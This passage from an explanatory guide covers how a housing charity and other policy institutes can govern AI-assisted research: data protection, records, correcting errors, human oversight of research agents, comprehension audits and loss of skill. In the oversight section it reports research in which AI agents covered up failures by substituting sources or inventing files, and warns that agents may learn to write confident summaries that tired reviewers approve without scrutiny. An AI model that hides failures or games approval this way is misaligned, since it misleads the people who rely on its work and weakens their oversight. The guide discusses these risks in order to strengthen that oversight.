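Tenants may tell the charity about illness, debt or a violent partner. If a researcher pastes their words into a public chatbot, no later check can undo the disclosure. The charity therefore needs a rule against this before the work starts, whereas a checker can still catch a false figure at the end.

Bader describes a mid-sized policy research organisation he advised, where an internal review found that staff were routinely pasting raw interview transcripts into public AI tools to sort them by theme. The staff meant well, but they exposed sensitive information and went beyond what the interviewees had agreed to. The organisation then allowed AI to summarise only anonymised transcripts, in a secure system that does not keep the data, and required human review before any finding entered a report.

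Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Neighbours can easily recognise a tenant who describes a fire in her block, her job at the local school and the month of her eviction. Someone who knows the case should decide what else to remove, and the tenant should know that a tool will process her words.

Policies differ on how far to trust a supplier's promise of security. AlgorithmWatch sorts information into three tiers: material that can go into any tool, material that can go only into approved tools, and material, such as personal data, that stays out of generative AI whatever the safeguards. The more permissive *Responsible AI Usage Policy* (2025) from Animal Charity Evaluators, a grant-maker, lets staff enter some sensitive information if they have turned off its use for training, but tells them not to enter passwords or anything an applicant has marked confidential. Edwards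 and colleagues would allow sensitive data in a tool that runs on the organisation's own machines.

The housing charity has no one who can judge a supplier's security, so AlgorithmWatch's strict tier suits it best for testimony. The charity can transcribe interviews by hand or with software that runs entirely on its own laptop. The 200 grant applications need the same caution because they contain addresses and often medical details. A spreadsheet can check the postcode and the £2,000 limit without sending anything to a chatbot.

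If a researcher does paste in a transcript, she should delete the conversation and tell the person responsible for data protection the same day. Under UK law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the charity also has to tell the tenant. A researcher who expects to lose her job over the mistake may well not report it in time.

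### Freelancers and partners

Most of these policies extend beyond employees. Those at HURIDOCS, RUSI and DemocracyNext cover contractors, and Stimson asks outside authors to share their planned use of AI before they start writing. Brookings, an American think tank, was early to do this. Its *Provisional Principles for the Use of Generative AI* (2024) applied to nonresident fellows and required people to tell a supervisor, reviewer or editor when AI had helped with internal work.

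A freelancer may never have read the charity's policy, so her contract should repeat the important parts. It should require her to declare which AI tools she used, keep confidential material out of them, and hand over a copy of every source with the relevant page marked. The last requirement is probably the most useful, because a writer who has to supply the page will usually have opened the document, and the marked page saves Doyle time when she checks the source. Doyle remains the owner, because the freelancer may be working for someone else when a journalist calls.

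Partners need a say over their own information. HURIDOCS lets them decide what counts as sensitive in the material they provide and set limits on its use. If a tenants' group allows the charity to quote its case files but not to put them into AI tools, everyone who works on the files should know and follow that limit. For a joint report, the partners should agree on one owner and follow whichever partner's data rules are stricter.

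### Corrections after publication

None of the six sets of rules in the table explains how to correct a published error that came from AI. Some of these organisations' general corrections policies may cover such errors, but AI errors pose a particular problem because they often occur in groups.

If a reader tells the charity that a study in its report does not exist, Doyle can check the record, which shows that a chatbot suggested 14 studies and that she kept nine. She can look up those nine first, which takes 45 minutes at five minutes each. Without the record, she would have to look up all 60 studies, which would take five hours, and a journalist may be waiting for an answer. If a second study from the chatbot turns out to be invented, she should check the rest of the report as well.

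The charity should publish an address for reporting errors and name the person who reads the messages. That person passes each complaint to the owner, but someone else should decide whether the owner's answer is good enough. The corrected report needs a dated note that explains what was wrong and whether it changes a conclusion. A note that said only "Updated references" would not tell readers of the earlier version that it had reported eviction notices as evictions.

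A correction on the website does not reach people who have already used the figure. The communications officer should write to the journalists, officials and funders who received the report, and correct the press release, the summary and any translation. If the error undermines the main finding, the charity should withdraw the report until someone has redone the analysis. Staff then add the error to the list they show new reviewers.

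### A record for each document or a policy alone

For an organisation that publishes a great deal, a general policy takes less staff time than a record for each document. Suppose the charity spends 15 hours writing a policy and each of its ten employees spends an hour discussing it. The policy takes 25 hours in the first year and fewer afterwards, however many documents the charity produces. If a record takes the owner 20 minutes and the checker ten, records for 30 AI-assisted documents add 15 hours a year.

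The policy shows what the charity told its staff to do, which may be all a signatory has to show under the EU's voluntary code. But it does not show what happened to a particular report. Deloitte also had review rules, and its staff did not follow them.

A record is better evidence than a policy because it contains claims that a trustee can test. A record can be false too, and a chatbot could produce a plausible one in seconds, but a trustee can check Doyle's by asking her to open three of the sources or show which figures Pickering sent back.

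A small organisation needs a policy of a page or two on data, roles and disclosure, and a record for important work. The record alone is not enough, because it is written too late to keep testimony out of a chatbot and does not tell a new employee which tools are safe. *Organizational Governance for AI-Assisted Analysis*, a chapter of an online book, argues that documentation should increase with the influence of the analysis, and that complete prompt histories are often unnecessary. The charity could therefore keep no record for an email about a meeting, write one line for a social media post that contains a figure, and write a full record for a report or a round of grants.

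Edwards and colleagues, by contrast, want staff to keep the prompts they use throughout a project. Prompts can help a checker see how a question led to a particular framing, and many tools save them automatically. But few checkers will read 200 pages of conversation, and the conversations may contain things the charity should not keep. A reasonable compromise is to save only the few prompts that shaped the question or the recommendations.

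No trial seems to have compared the whole arrangement of an owner, a checker and a record with working without it. The case for naming people and keeping records therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on the failures of organisations that could not show who had checked what.

The charity can at least watch for signs that its arrangement has become a formality. If it has 30 records after a year and no checker has sent anything back, either the drafts were very good or nobody was reading them closely. The charity could plant a few errors in the next draft to help find out which is true.

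## Oversight when AI agents do most of the research

The housing charity's procedure gives a person something to check at each of eight steps. But an AI agent can search, extract figures, analyse them and draft a chapter from a single instruction. Unless someone tells it to pause, it will have made most of the choices that shape the work before Ruth Doyle, who owns the report, and Martin Pickering, who checks it, see anything.

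Suppose Doyle asks an agent why evictions rose in the borough. The agent finds 300 documents, skips 90 scanned ones it cannot read, leaves out two years with missing data and tests 20 possible causes. The draft mentions only the one cause that seemed to matter. If none of the 20 has any real effect, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Pickering could repeat the published calculation and get the same result without discovering the problem, because the draft leaves out the other 19 tests.

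The agent's account of the run may not reveal this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents covered up failures, for instance by replacing a source they could not open or making up a file. They also describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. So Doyle needs the raw record of searches and calculations as well as the agent's summary, and should compare the two in a few places.

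### In, on and over the loop

People often promise to keep a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person will see or when she can intervene. The related phrases "on the loop" and "over the loop" have no fixed meanings either, but these definitions separate them usefully:

| Position | What the person sees | When she can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The agent's proposed next step, or the results of the last stage | Before the agent continues, because it waits for her |
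| On the loop | A live record of the run, or alerts | During the run, but the agent continues unless she stops it |
| Over the loop | The finished work, and often the pattern across many runs | Before a run, by setting limits, and afterwards, by rejecting the result or changing the limits |

By these definitions, Pickering is over the loop if he sees only the finished draft, even if the charity's policy describes him as in the loop. He can still stop publication, but by then the agent may already have built three chapters on a wrong definition.

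A person on the loop is well placed to stop an action, such as an email to the council that the agent should not send, but she will struggle to judge an analysis because the agent works through documents faster than she can read them.

Being in the loop is a stronger position only if the person has something worth examining. If an agent asks Doyle for permission to open each of 300 documents, Doyle will soon click "yes" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, and they suspect that it also harms future systems. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, agents may learn from tired reviewers to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

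One of their suggestions is that agents finish a logical unit of work and then present it for review as a whole. For the charity, this could mean three pauses:

- After the search, Doyle sees which documents the agent found and which it left out.
- After the extraction, she sees each figure with its definition and page number.
- Before the drafting, she sees every analysis the agent ran, including those that found nothing.

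At an hour each, these pauses would take her half a day. She would have a good chance of noticing at the second pause that the agent had counted eviction notices as evictions, and at the third that it had tried 20 causes. Mitchell and colleagues based their suggestions on research into other kinds of automation and did not test them on agents.

### More output than anyone can read

Suppose a run produces a 40-page draft and 560 pages of notes, tables, code and search records. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each page can check 75 pages in a working day, so she would need eight days to read all 600. If she has one day, she can read one page in eight, and she will probably miss a bad decision that appears on only one page.

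The charity would do better to choose what its reviewer reads than to hire another reviewer, who wouldn't help for long because the agent can produce another 600 pages the next night. In one day she can read the 40 pages the charity intends to publish and a 35-page list of the agent's main choices. This covers every published claim, but she still has to check the list against the raw record and the references against their sources.

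Software projects offer some evidence of how review changes as output grows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent. Where the researchers detected no AI use, a second person still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36 per cent for changes with detected AI use.

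A count of completed reviews of ordinary changes would not have shown this decline. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them, and some contributors may have used AI without leaving a trace. A think tank could still record how long its checkers spend on each report, because they may read less carefully while approving the same number of reports.

### How good the agents' research is

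The volume would matter less if agents reliably did good research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful computers.

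The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". An agent studying evictions would make the same mistake if it found that advice centres had no effect in three boroughs and concluded that they have no effect anywhere.

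Both agents also gave up on ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit. A research organisation therefore cannot assume that an agent has followed an instruction to search for contrary evidence.

The agents' AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors later raised. The reviewer built into the agents' set-up never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, but it listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although the research itself needed rethinking. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the built-in reviewer would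 have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Confident predictions of failure also warrant caution. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not.

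Outsiders often cannot check this kind of research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in AI. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but only 38 per cent had released the run records or random-number settings needed to reproduce a result. Only 38 per cent reported any method of checking that a finding was new. Ding and colleagues call this the "verification gap". They describe the novelty figure as a rough guide, because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about it than about released files.

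The most trustworthy results in their survey come from fields with an automatic test, such as mathematics, where software can check every step of a formal proof. No program can decide whether closing an advice centre caused evictions. A policy institute that uses agents therefore depends more on a full record of what the agent searched, excluded and calculated, so that another researcher can repeat the work or object to it.

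### Comprehension audits

Even a full record doesn't show that anyone at the organisation understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for that understanding with a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research. They designed it for the leading AI laboratories, where AI now writes most new code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher they quote, writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

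The audit would work like this:

1. Auditors choose a piece of work, either at random or because there are signs that nobody read it closely. They study it and prepare questions before telling the team.
2. They call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results. The short notice leaves little time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis, the team explains the design, the reasons for important decisions, the findings and the ways in which the work could fail. Team members may use software to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
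4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. To pass, the team needs at least one person who can answer adequately on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry currently understands.
5. After a failure, the laboratory pauses the release of everything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

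The team can appeal, and a failure should not count against anyone's career. Bodkin and colleagues hope this will make people less inclined to cheat. The audit concerns what people understood when they approved the work, so they have to disclose anything they learned afterwards.

The main limit of these audits is that they test only whether a team understands its work, and a team can understand its work thoroughly and still make errors of scientific judgement. No laboratory has yet tried the audits, and nobody knows whether teams that pass make fewer mistakes. They would also take a lot of auditors' time. The proposed pilot would need about 1,000 hours for 22 audits, or roughly 45 hours each.

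A policy institute would need a much smaller version. Suppose it publishes 40 AI-assisted reports a year and examines the owners of six, at least some of them chosen at random. A researcher from another team spends three hours with the report and its record, then gives the owner a day's notice of a one-hour meeting. The owner may open the report and its sources, but no chatbot. The examiner could ask:

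- Why did you choose this question, and what did you leave out?
- Which documents did the agent exclude, and do you agree?
- What exactly does the main figure count?
- Which analyses did the agent run that the report does not mention?
- What is the best evidence against your conclusion?

An owner who doesn't know whether her main figure counts evictions or eviction notices would fail the examination. The institute would then either hold the report until she had gone back to the sources and could answer, or cut the claims nobody could explain. Six examinations would take about 30 hours of staff time a year, including the owners' hour in each meeting.

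Colleagues may hesitate to fail one another, so two institutes could exchange examiners. The examiner also has to distinguish understanding from confidence, since a nervous researcher may know her report better than a fluent one does. The institute would still have to check the references, because a report's owner can explain a cited study well even if the study does not exist.

### Losing the skill to check

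People who no longer do research themselves may gradually become worse at judging it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a version of this problem in industry, where automating a process can add to the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails, but Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. She also observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not automate (quoted on the aviation website Inner Airmanship, 2018).

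Mitchell and colleagues' argument that "oversight degrades the overseer" also applies to a researcher who reviews an agent's drafts. She gets the disputed definitions and contradictory sources, but may no longer read enough routine material to recognise what is unusual.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs.

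Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write all the code averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 per cent and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show whether experienced researchers lose what they already know.

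For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 hospital staff, mainly cancer specialists, who had begun to use AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15 per cent faster and the usual measures of quality improved. But one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The hospital's figures could not show a loss of skill because they measured the specialists and the AI together. The study relied mostly on interviews, workshops and observation, and had no comparison group, so it shows that experienced staff noticed a decline in their skills but not how large it was.

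Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI erodes skill formation across a whole population, because records of AI use show which tasks people complete but not what they could do alone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the series of actions an agent asks people to authorise is harder to keep track of than the documents a search engine gives them to evaluate. They are replying to people who expect the problem to fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines.

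For policy research, On Think Tanks distinguishes between assistance, where AI helps with a task, and substitution, where it replaces the work through which people form their judgement, such as reading, interviewing, debating and revising. Suppose Doyle interviews 20 tenants and learns that many moved out as soon as they received a notice, before any court was involved. If an agent later reports that court records show fewer evictions, she has a reason to doubt that fewer people lost their homes. If an agent had summarised the interviews for her, she might have read the same fact in a list of 30 themes and forgotten it.

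This account of judgement is plausible, but On Think Tanks offers no measurements to support it. The charity can protect itself with little extra work by having each researcher write one chapter a year without AI, from the first search to the final revision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such regular unaided work. New staff probably need more of it, because they do not yet have the knowledge that Pickering uses in his checks.

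### Three views of how much to delegate

The strictest view is that people must understand everything they publish. Bodkin and colleagues call it meaningless to approve work without understanding it, and their argument applies to any organisation that has to answer questions about its work. A director who cannot explain a recommendation to a minister has nothing to add to what the agent wrote. The rule also restricts a think tank less than an AI laboratory, because few officials will read more than 40 pages anyway.

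Taken too literally, however, this rule would prevent useful work. An institute may learn a good deal by having AI classify an archive of 100,000 official statements, even though no one can read them all. Its researchers can still understand the method, the definitions and the results of tests on cases they have read themselves.

Others think it is enough for AI systems to check one another while people examine a sample. People get tired after hours of checking, and in the experiment with emissions figures they caught fewer than a third of the definition errors. An AI system can check all 600 pages in minutes and repeat the check after every edit. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, who writes that staff there "have really no choice" but to have one AI system read another's output. A policy institute can avoid having to rely on AI checks by producing less.

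The main danger is that the checker shares the writer's blind spots, or that one misleads the other, as in Liu and Gao's experiment. Checking a sample of pages will not reveal a study that the agent never found. Software checks also do not count as human review under the EU's labelling rule.

A third group would keep some work away from AI, however well it performs. On Think Tanks reports that a paper iNNOV8's AI system generated under human supervision sorts research tasks into three zones. In the first, AI does limited or mechanical tasks. In the second, it contributes more, so the organisation has to supervise it closely and disclose its use. In the third, AI should not replace people. This zone includes collecting primary data, doing research with the communities concerned, bringing people together and arguing about what ought to happen.

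The case for this third zone would hold even if AI made no mistakes. A tenant may be willing to tell a person she trusts, but not a machine, about a violent partner. If an organisation recommends that landlords lose a legal power, a person there should have weighed what those landlords would lose. However, interviews by people cost more, so a charity might afford only ten when a chatbot could interview 200 tenants. Some tenants may also prefer to describe their debts to a machine.

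Part of the disagreement is factual and could be tested. Researchers could plant errors in agent-written reports, including wrong definitions and missing studies. Experts would read some of the reports in full, and AI systems would check the rest while people read a sample of those. If AI checks and sampling caught as many serious errors as full reading, supporters of the strict view could no longer claim that it is more accurate, but they could still insist that someone be able to explain the result.

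The effect on skill would take longer to measure. An institute, or several together, could randomly assign new researchers either to do their own reading and interviews or mainly to review agents' work. After a year, both groups would look for errors in the same reports without AI. Fan proposes a similar programme that would link people's records of AI use to independent tests and vary whether AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. If the reviewers did as well as the others, there would be less reason to reserve reading and interviewing for people.

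The charity has to decide for itself whether it owes tenants a human listener and whether it may campaign for a policy that nobody there has thought through, because no experiment can settle either question. Until there is better evidence on the other questions, it can let AI check the 560 pages of working material, have people read and understand the 40 pages it publishes, and have its staff conduct the interviews and choose the recommendations.
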